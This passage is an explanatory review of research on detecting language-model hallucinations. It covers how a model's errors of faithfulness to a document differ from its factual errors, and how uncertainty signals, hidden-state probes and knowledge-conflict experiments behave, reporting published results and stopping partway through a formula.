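# Detecting when a language model contradicts its documents, and when it misremembers

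## What is the difference between contradicting a document and misremembering a fact?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions draw on two sources. One is parametric knowledge, or the model's memory, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The other is the context, which is everything the model receives for the current task, including instructions, earlier conversation, documents and tool results. The model may misremember a fact, or it may depart from a document in its context. Both errors appear in equally fluent prose, and people commonly call both "hallucination".

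*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example in which a model contradicts a document without misremembering the fact. The document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. That answer is true, but it is wrong for anyone who wanted to know what the document contains, because nothing in the document supports it. Someone checking the answer against an encyclopedia would miss this error, which they would catch by checking it against the document.

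Two properties are in play here. Factuality is whether an output is true of the world, regardless of the context. Faithfulness is whether the context supports the output, regardless of whether it is true. Either can hold without the other:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| True | The document gives 1998; the model answers 1998 | The document gives 2001; the model answers 1998 |
| False | The document gives 2001; the model answers 2001 | The document gives 2001; the model answers 1994 |

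A model can misremember, in the plain sense, without any document. If it is given only the question and wrongly answers 1994, it has made a factuality error, and faithfulness does not apply because there is no document to contradict. When a model repeats the false answer 2001 from the document, it has done what the task required, and the error is in the document.

Researchers disagree about whether a true but unfaithful answer is an error. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and accepted additions from background knowledge if they were factual and improved the summary. For instance, one system correctly added "2016" to a mention of a London mayoral election when the article did not give the year. But their annotators found that over 90% of the material added from outside the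 articles was wrong. The systems were small by present standards, so this percentage probably does not apply to current models.

The better argument for strictness is that in many uses the document is the authority. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, a method for checking answers against retrieved text, give the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so what the model learned in training is irrelevant. A model that prefers its memory happens to give the right year for Google, but it would give the wrong answer about a policy that changed last month.

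### Four departures from a document

The Google answer is an override, in which the model's memory replaces what the document contains. A misreading also contradicts the document, but with material taken from it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model answers with the errors marked by hand, includes a misreading in an answer about ultrasound scans. The passage recommends 3D scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and puts the best pictures between 24 and 30 weeks. The model gave the recommended range, 20 to 32 weeks, as the range for the best pictures. The Google answer would be a misreading if the document gave 2001 for the founding and 2004 for the stock-market listing, and the model gave 2004 as the founding year.

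An unsupported addition is a claim that the context neither states nor contradicts. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a description states that a restaurant takes credit cards, which may well be true, but the restaurant's record has no information about this.

The remaining departure is answering a question that the document does not settle. The document may not mention the founding year, or it may give 2001 in one paragraph and 2003 in another. A faithful model would point out the gap or the conflict rather than pick a year. Hajji and colleagues test for this with passages that contradict themselves and with SQuAD-v2, a set of reading questions, half of which have no answer in the passage. This departure partly overlaps with unsupported additions, since any year is unsupported if the document gives none. But the model could have left out the remark about credit cards and kept the rest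 of its answer, whereas here it should have declined to answer.

Override and misreading have different causes, but the model's answer doesn't always show which one occurred. If the document that gives 2001 for the founding also mentions 1998 for another event, the answer 1998 could have come from memory or from the wrong sentence. An annotator can see that the answer contradicts the document but not where the year came from. Identifying the source is called source attribution, and it is one reason researchers look inside the model.

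Deployed systems also depart from the record. In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues evaluated a tool from the medical-records company Epic that summarizes patients' notes in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results. An automated detector broke 671 summaries into 40,452 single checkable facts and flagged 11.79% of them. That figure is rough because the researchers validated the detector against physicians on only five summaries, where the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 facts. If every disagreement were a false alarm and the same rate held across all the summaries, about a quarter of the flags would be mistaken.

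The tool also used, on average, only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. A summary could be faithful to those notes and still contradict the rest of the chart. It would count as unfaithful only if the context is defined as the whole record rather than the notes the tool used.

### The dispute over names

Researchers often mean different things by the same word for these errors. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" in this field to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. The term later spread to summaries, and then to fluent falsehoods of any kind.

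Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations by where the material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information that is not there. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) credits the same two categories to earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but defines them by how the output relates to the source. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output cannot be verified from it. The two definitions classify the answer in the Google example differently. It is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues because the year 1998 is nowhere in the document, but intrinsic for Ji and colleagues because it contradicts the document.

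*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input context. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data, in a case where the context neither supports nor refutes the claim. The paper treats factuality separately because a model can give a wrong answer that agrees with its training data. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, which is out of date but not a hallucination under these definitions. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the model answers a question about that document with "Paris", the answer does count as a hallucination.

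Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replace the older pair of terms with factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. They define faithfulness hallucination broadly, to include departures from the user's instructions and self-contradiction as well as departures from the context.

Unsupported additions cause further trouble. The definition of "intrinsic" in *HalluLens* includes content that the input does not support, and Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, apply it that way, so that a true but unmentioned detail counts as intrinsic. For Ji and colleagues the same detail is extrinsic. Applied to three answers about Google, the schemes come out roughly as follows:

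| Scheme | Document gives 2001; answer is 1998 | Document gives 2001; answer is "2001, in California" | No document; answer is 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Outside the scheme |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic, with world knowledge as the source |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic, as Agnimo and colleagues apply it | Extrinsic, if the training data do not support 1994 |
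| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, on a broad reading | Factuality |

(The table assumes that the document does not mention California.) Usage still has not converged. *Unmasking Hallucinations* (2026) uses "intrinsic" only for a mismatch between what the model has learned and the facts, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in *HalluLens*.

Hajji and colleagues object to classifying errors by faithfulness and factuality. They argue that this counts any true answer as faithful, so the answer 1998 would go undetected. Huang and colleagues' definitions avoid this serious defect because they count any departure from the context as a faithfulness error, even if the answer is true. The objection does apply if faithfulness and factuality are treated as a single scale.

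Liu and colleagues propose avoiding this disagreement by having each evaluation specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a conflict policy (which source wins when two disagree). Every claim in an output is then true, false or unknown relative to those choices, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. For example, 1998 is false if the reference is the document but true if it is the real world. This approach clears up most of the confusion, but it doesn't settle how to treat unsupported additions. They are "unknown" and so not hallucinations under this definition, while Yu and colleagues treat them as violations.

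The rest of this report uses "faithfulness" and "factuality" as defined alongside the Google example. It uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" only for results that researchers reported under those names.

### The machinery

Some detectors compare texts. Others read numbers inside the model, and following them takes a few terms.

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in this research, has 32 layers. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state, and in Llama-3.1-8B it holds 4,096 numbers. Within each layer, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, each computing its own weight for every earlier position and mixing the contents of those positions into the current hidden state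 in proportion to the weights. A second step, confusingly also called a layer (the feed-forward layer), then transforms each hidden state separately, without access to other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again.

In the Google case, the document's "2001" appears earlier in the sequence, and attention has to carry it to the position where the answer begins. If 1998 appears nowhere in the context, the model has to produce it from its weights. Researchers often trace such recalled facts to the feed-forward layers.

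Documents usually reach a model through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search step finds passages relevant to the question, and software inserts them into the prompt before the model writes its answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) point out in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that retrieval cannot guarantee that the model uses the passages.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a hidden state. The simplest one that Brink and colleagues train computes

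p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b on examples with known labels and leave the language model itself unchanged. If the probe works on new examples, the hidden state carries information about the property, though it does not follow that the model makes any use of that information. Other detectors rely on uncertainty signals, such as semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among several answers sampled from one prompt.

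### RAGTruth and AUROC

Most faithfulness detectors are tested on the same dataset, RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to each of six models, producing 17,790 responses. The inputs were everyday questions with three retrieved passages each, news articles to summarize, and structured records of restaurants and nightlife venues to turn into prose. Two people independently marked the words in each response that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it, and responses on which they differed considerably got a third review. They agreed on whether there was an error in 91.8% of responses, and on 78.8% of the marked spans. *LUMINA* (2025) gives the usual split of 15,090 responses for training detectors and 2,700 for testing them.

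At least one marked span appears in 43.1% of the responses, but the rate depends heavily on the task and the model. It is 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for the business descriptions. GPT-4 has errors in about 14% of its responses, and Mistral-7B in about 66%. All six models date from 2023, but researchers were still testing on their responses in September 2026, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). A good score on RAGTruth is therefore evidence that a detector catches errors made by older, mostly small models.

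It is also evidence about a particular mix of errors. Unsupported additions outnumber contradictions, especially in question answering, so a detector could do well on RAGTruth while missing many cases like the Google one. The annotators marked unsupported statements as errors even when they might be true, though an extra label lets users exclude those. They also marked it as an error when the model wrote "no" for an empty field in a business record. That rule is defensible, but this error is rather different from contradicting a document.

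The usual score for a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold for flagging an answer, and it doesn't depend on how common errors are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead anyone who wants to deploy one. If a detector catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, about 87 of every 100 flags are correct when 43% of answers are bad, as in RAGTruth. When 2% are bad, only about 16 of every 100 flags are correct, even though the AUROC is the same.

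RAGTruth's labels also have problems. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier re-annotation of 408 RAGTruth responses raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Their own re-annotation, which covers most of the test portion, found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original labels. The exact increases call for some caution, because span counts depend partly on how finely annotators divide the text, and Yu and colleagues tested their own detector on the data they relabelled. Still, if the original annotators missed even a good part of these errors, a detector that correctly flags them is charged with false positives.

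## What do signals of a model's uncertainty about its own knowledge measure?

Suppose someone asks a model for the year of Google's founding and gives it no document. If the model learned the year in training, 1998 should come out with high probability, and it should come out again when the person repeats the question. If it learned nothing about the matter, it will usually produce a year anyway, but a different one on different attempts. Most uncertainty signals rest on this contrast. They catch many errors that come from ignorance, and they do much worse when a model firmly recalls something that happens to be wrong. (The experiments below ask questions without a document unless noted. When a document is present, these signals miss errors for further reasons.)

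### Token probability and semantic entropy

The signal that takes the least compute is token probability, the probability that the model assigned to the token it wrote. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the answer's first token, or the gap in probability between the two most likely candidates for that token. Other versions average the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer or take the lowest one.

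A low probability can simply reflect doubt about wording. A model that always gives the right year could still begin its answer with "1998", "In" or "Google", and the probability then splits among these openings. Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. The researcher samples several answers to the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate model judges. The entropy over the groups is

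H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the answers that fall in group i. Suppose that ten sampled answers give 1998 four times, 1996 three times, 1999 twice and 2001 once. Then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 1.28 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For ten answers, the entropy H ranges from 0 if they all agree to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if they all differ.

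The formula doesn't use the true year. If 1996 came up four times and 1998 three times, H would still be 1.28. If all ten answers gave 1996, H would be 0, the same as for a model that always answers correctly. So semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers vary in meaning, and it detects errors only to the extent that wrong answers vary more than right ones.

Published values are not always comparable, because researchers compute the quantity differently. Some count answers, as above, and others use the probabilities the model gave those answers. The formula in Simhi and colleagues averages −ln p over the groups without weighting them by size, which would give 1.51 in the example.

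Another signal is P(True), the probability the model assigns to "yes" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. All of these signals use only the model's outputs.

### Probes and their labels

Probes read the hidden states instead. Azaria and Mitchell introduced the approach in 2023 with SAPLMA, which predicts whether a statement is true. Semantic entropy probes, which came a year later, predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy would be high, so that a single run of the model can replace ten.

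Probes like SAPLMA and semantic entropy probes differ mainly in their training labels. When the model wrongly answers 1996 ten times out of ten, the correct label is "false" for a probe like SAPLMA but "low entropy" for a semantic entropy probe, so even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss the error. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the same criticism in *The Confidence Manifold* and found that probes trained on stand-ins for entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

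Training a probe on true and false labels only partly solves the problem, because the probe can use any property of the hidden state that helps predict the labels. Models carry a signal of how obscure a person is, so if most of the false answers in the training data are about obscure people, a probe can do well by detecting obscurity.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of whether a model knows an entity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognizable meaning. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model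 got them all wrong. One direction was active almost only on known names, such as "Michael Jordan", and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan".

The researchers then changed the strength of these directions while the model ran. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to answer questions about. Part of the mechanism is that the "unknown" direction reduces attention to the name in the later heads that fetch facts about it.

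Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) described a similar mechanism in the company's model Claude. As VentureBeat reported, Claude has a default circuit that makes it decline to answer, and recognizing a familiar entity suppresses that circuit. This can happen even when Claude recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact, which leads it to give a wrong answer.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) later measured this gap between recognizing a name and knowing the fact. It tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Simple measures of how concentrated the model's activity was before it wrote anything separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. They also separated famous names from obscure real ones, so the signal does not depend on invented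 names looking odd. The smallest model separated the names about as well as the largest, but it knew much less about the famous athletes. When Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and graded them strictly, the smallest model got all five right for none of the athletes, and the largest did so for 19. More lenient grading raised these counts to 6 and 33.

Among the famous athletes, the concentration measures separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.87, although it was worse at recognizing invented names. This makes sense, because repeated answers to a question carry information about the particular fact, while familiarity concerns only the name. A linear probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but its results varied too erratically across models and grading thresholds to be reliable. Similarly, the best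 direction Ferrando and colleagues found for predicting wrong answers, as opposed to unknown names, had an AUROC of 0.73.

Familiarity seems to come largely from exposure in training. In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), the familiarity score rose with the number of views of an entity's Polish Wikipedia page, but mainly in models with extra training on Polish text. The correlation was 0.10 in one base model and 0.28 in the version with extra Polish training. The follow-up also repeated the steering experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Moving the hidden state one way along a single familiarity direction raised refusals about famous entities from 24% to 100%, and moving it the other way cut refusals about unknown entities from 73% to zero.

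Many models carry the signal but answer anyway. The Bielik models refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of whom did not exist. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They compare the scores of two tokens before the model writes anything: the most likely token to begin an answer and the most likely token to begin a phrase like "I don't know". Across ten models, the difference in scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. They traced the decision to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers. The earlier ones push the model towards answering, and the later ones counteract this, often too weakly. Two of the three question sets include a passage, so the result is only partly about stored knowledge.

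### Wrong answers that come from recall

If these signals mostly track how well a model can recall something about a name, they should fail when it recalls something strongly and wrongly. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which distinguishes two kinds of error. In an unassociated hallucination, a model that has learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete the sentence "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". In an associated hallucination, a model trained on many texts where Barack Obama's name appears near "Chicago" may complete the same sentence about him with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. This error is called associated because the link between Obama and Chicago is real and the model has learned it well.

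The researchers took 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into a sentence to complete, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". They gave every sentence to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. To sort the wrong answers, they ran each model again while blocking later positions from attending to the subject's name. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A large change means the answer depended on the name. Errors with a change above the average for correct answers counted as associated, and the rest as unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral's numbers were similar.

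When a model recalls a fact about a person correctly, early layers add information about the person to the hidden states of the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the last position, and upper layers extract the answer. Associated errors went through the same steps. For attention, this follows partly from how the researchers sorted the errors. But corrupting the hidden states of the name and of the last position also disrupted associated errors much as it disrupted correct answers. In a plot of the hidden states at layer 25, unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while associated errors lay among the correct answers.

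Cheang and colleagues then measured how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. On LLaMA the AUROCs were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state of the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
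| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views do as well as token probability in both columns of the table, even though they contain no information about the answer or the model. A detector can therefore reach 0.87 on unassociated errors just by measuring how famous the person is.

This is the main reason to think that the signals track recall rather than truth. Whether "Chicago" is true depends on where Obama was born, but the model's computation need not reflect that. A strong link between two names produces much the same computation whether or not it answers the question. Recall and truth are correlated in most test sets because most errors come from weak recall (84% of LLaMA's did here). A detector of weak recall will therefore appear to detect falsehoods, and its score will depend on what share of the test's errors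 come from weak recall.

Among the least viewed people, about 1% of LLaMA's errors were associated, compared with about 29% among the most viewed. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, the mix of errors they see may well be worse than in a test full of obscure names, with a larger share of associated errors.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

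The experiment covers only fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and it tests two small models from 2024. The score of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states do carry some information about associated errors. Cheang and colleagues claim only that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, and their results support that.

### Where a probe gets its verdict

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a related division by studying the probes themselves in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*. Using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions, they trained a probe to recognize wrong answers, then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They call the cases where this flipped the probe's prediction question-anchored. In the other cases, which they call answer-anchored, the probe's output hardly changed, either then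 or when they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone.

The answer-anchored signal can be useful, but it doesn't test whether an answer is correct. "Columbia" is the right capital for South Carolina and the wrong one for North Carolina, and a probe whose output stays the same without the question can't distinguish the two cases. The probe may be detecting something that often accompanies errors, such as vague phrasing or a rare name. Luo and colleagues describe the signal as evidence about truthfulness contained in the answer itself, which seems to overstate what it measures.

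The models answered question-anchored cases more accurately. These cases tended to involve popular entities, while answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure ones. This fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that information flows strongly from a familiar name and weakly from an unfamiliar one. However, Luo and colleagues did not separately examine wrong answers that rest on a strong association, so their results don't show how well the question-anchored signal would work in cases like Obama and Chicago.

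In these experiments, probes captured more than token confidence. On PopQA, which asks for single facts about entities, the lowest token score in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.85 with Llama-3-8B, and an ordinary probe gave 0.89. On HotpotQA, where a question combines several facts, the token score gave 0.61 and the probe 0.82. Adjusting the attention between question and answer according to the type of case raised the probe's AUROC to 0.94 on PopQA and 0.88 on HotpotQA.

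### Confident errors

The errors in Cheang and colleagues' experiment might still come from missing knowledge, since a model could link Obama to Chicago without ever having learned about Honolulu. Simhi and colleagues isolated errors that missing knowledge could not explain. They asked three open models general-knowledge questions six times each, and counted a model as having the knowledge only if all six answers were right. They then changed the wording around the question. Llama-3.1-8B consistently gave the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox".

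After such changes, models gave wrong answers to about 4% to 14% of the questions they had consistently answered correctly, depending on the model, the questions and the wording. To check that the models had the knowledge, Simhi and colleagues shifted their hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. This fixed 13% to 21% of these errors, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the models had never answered correctly.

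They then measured certainty with token probability, the gap between the top two tokens, and semantic entropy. For each signal they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors fell on the "certain" side of the threshold, depending on the model, the signal and the question set. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions also made token probability less informative. About 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, while about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

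A model can give a wrong answer, with no sign of uncertainty in its output, even when it has the right answer available. Low semantic entropy therefore does not show that the model lacks a better answer.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For most of them, uncertainty should be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, because a model that has learned a popular myth will tend to repeat it each time, and the samples will agree. Cho and colleagues tested output signals on TruthfulQA with four models. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on Qwen2-7B and between 0.55 and 0.60 across the four, only slightly better than guessing. Token entropy and P(True) did no better on the whole.

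### Do hidden states encode correctness after all?

The same experiment contains the best evidence against the view that internal states reflect only recall. Probes on the hidden states of those four models reached 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA, where semantic entropy was nearly useless. The hidden states contained information that distinguished the myths from the correct answers, even though the output did not distinguish them.

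Simhi and colleagues report that two other groups, Orgad and colleagues and Gekhman and colleagues, had already found in 2025 that a probe can recover correct knowledge while the model is writing a wrong answer. According to Luo and colleagues, Orgad and colleagues got the strongest signal from the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Columbia" in a long sentence about South Carolina. Cheang and colleagues instead analyzed the "last token", the position from which the model is about to produce its answer. A probe that reads the answer's own tokens might do better on associated errors than their 0.69.

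The confident errors in *HACK* also give this view some support. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, while a probe on hidden states did only slightly worse. If the hidden states held only a measure of certainty, the probe should have done much worse on the confident errors too. A probe trained on errors from one style of prompt also worked almost as well on errors from another.

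But it is hard to say that the TruthfulQA probes detect truth, because a probe that detected truth in general should not need retraining for each kind of question. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA and applied it to three other question sets, its average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, it was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99 there, and its direction in the hidden state was almost perpendicular to the first probe's. Brzezinka notes that Orgad and colleagues' probes also failed to carry over between datasets.

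Training on several datasets at once raised the average considerably, to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models that Cho and colleagues tried. This suggests that the hidden states contain some component of correctness that different kinds of question share, but that component is harder to identify. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length, and their probe still worked when they paraphrased the answers. However, a TruthfulQA probe could still be detecting statements that sound like popular myths, regardless of who makes them or how they word them.

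The setting was also easier than real use. Cho and colleagues inserted correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, rather than having the models write their own, and read the hidden state at the end of each. A model's hidden state may well show that a supplied answer is wrong, yet show no such sign when the model makes an error in its own writing. The internal method's advantage over output signals also disappeared on ordinary questions. On three standard question sets with Qwen2-7B, it scored 0.91 to 0.97, compared with 0.93 to 0.95 for P(True).

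The results of 0.94 on misconceptions and 0.69 on associated errors may differ because of what else the model has learned. Training data often contain a famous myth together with its correction, so the model may have stored both, and a hidden state could reflect the conflict. The name of someone's mother rarely comes with a correction, so a model that has linked the wrong name to that person may have no right name stored to conflict with it. This is a guess, because Cheang and colleagues did not check whether their models could produce the right answer on another attempt, and Simhi and colleagues did not sort their errors by association.

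An experiment that did both would do much to settle the dispute. If probes catch associated errors only when the model can also produce the right answer, they detect a conflict between stored facts. That would be more useful than a measure of familiarity, but it still wouldn't be a measure of truth, because a model that learned only the wrong answer in training has no conflict for a probe to find.

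## When does a model follow the document, and when its memory?

A knowledge conflict occurs when a document in the prompt contradicts the answer a model gives from memory. For example, a model might reliably give 1998 as the year Google was founded, while the document gives 2001. Researchers create thousands of these conflicts to test whether models follow the document or their memory. They first ask a question without a document and record the answer. Then they write or alter a document to support a different answer, ask again with the document in the prompt, and count how often the new answer matches the document, the old answer or neither.

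The usual summary of these counts is the memorization ratio

M = m / (m + d)

where m is the number of answers that match the model's memory and d is the number that match the document. If a model keeps its own answer 30 times in 100, takes the document's answer 50 times and gives something else 20 times, M is 30/80, or 0.375. The other 20 answers drop out of the formula. Some of them may be misreadings, so a low ratio doesn't show that the model read the document correctly.

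A simple text search can also miscount how often a model follows the document. A model might reply that the document gives 2001 but the real year is 1998, and a program that searches for "2001" would count that reply as following the document. *Context-DPO* (2024), which trains models to follow their context, therefore excludes replies that negate the document's answer or include the original answer. That makes sense for scoring, although a reader might well find such a reply the most useful.

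### Crude swaps and coherent documents

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) introduced the standard design in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that the model had answered correctly from a passage, then replaced every mention of the answer in that passage with another answer of the same type, such as a person for a person. If the model still gave the original answer, which was no longer in the passage, that answer must have come from its weights. For example, one altered passage had the United States declaring war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

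They fine-tuned models, small by today's standards, to answer questions from retrieved passages. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of search queries, gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75% of the time. On questions like those in training, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The ratio also rose when the training passages often lacked the answer. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6%.

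These systems therefore seem to have learned to prefer memory largely through fine-tuning. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) supports this. A model trained with several passages per question relied on memory in less than 3.6% of cases on Natural Questions and less than 8.5% on a trivia set.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested general-purpose chat models and questioned the method of swapping names in a text. When they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the US capital and the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington. But the rest of the sentence pointed to Washington, so the model may have kept its answer because the edited text made no sense. So they had ChatGPT write full passages instead, each supporting an answer that contradicted the model's memory, and kept those that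 a separate model judged to support that answer. Where the memory was wrong, the passage could give the true answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after seeing a passage that supported its original answer, since its memory was evidently not firm.

The models then followed the documents far more often. The memorization ratios on PopQA depended on how many passages supported each side:

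| Passages supporting memory | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Xie and colleagues describe the results with mixed passages as a strong confirmation bias. That description fits GPT-4, but ChatGPT slightly favored the opposing passage when there was one on each side. The order of the passages also affected the ratio, which for one small model, Llama2-7B, was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

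These figures suggest that a model of that generation would rarely override a coherent document if that was the only thing in its context. It is much more likely to do so if the remembered answer also appears in the prompt, as it often would in search results.

### Firm memories and implausible documents

Unlike those two studies, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) also varied how far the altered answer was from the truth. Its 1,294 questions cover drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, but the reference page gives 30 mg. With the correct page, GPT-4o answered 30 mg, and with a page altered to say 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When the page was altered to say 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

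When the model's memory was right and the document wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the memory wrong, both gave the document's answer about 90% of the time. So Claude Opus was better at telling the two situations apart, not just more likely to rely on its memory.

Wu and colleagues also compared these choices with the token probability of the answer the model gave without a document. As that probability rose, models followed the document less often. The slope lay between −0.1 and −0.45 depending on the subject, so even a rise in probability from 0 to 1 would lower the rate of following the document by at most 45 percentage points. A model is therefore more likely to override the document when its memory is firm, but the firmness of its memory doesn't settle which one it follows.

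GPT-4 also followed documents less when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment than when the prompt demanded strict adherence. Adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer, from 58% to 38%.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed separate measures for the influence of the document and the resistance of the memory. The persuasion score of a context c, for a question q about some entity, is

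ψ(c) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

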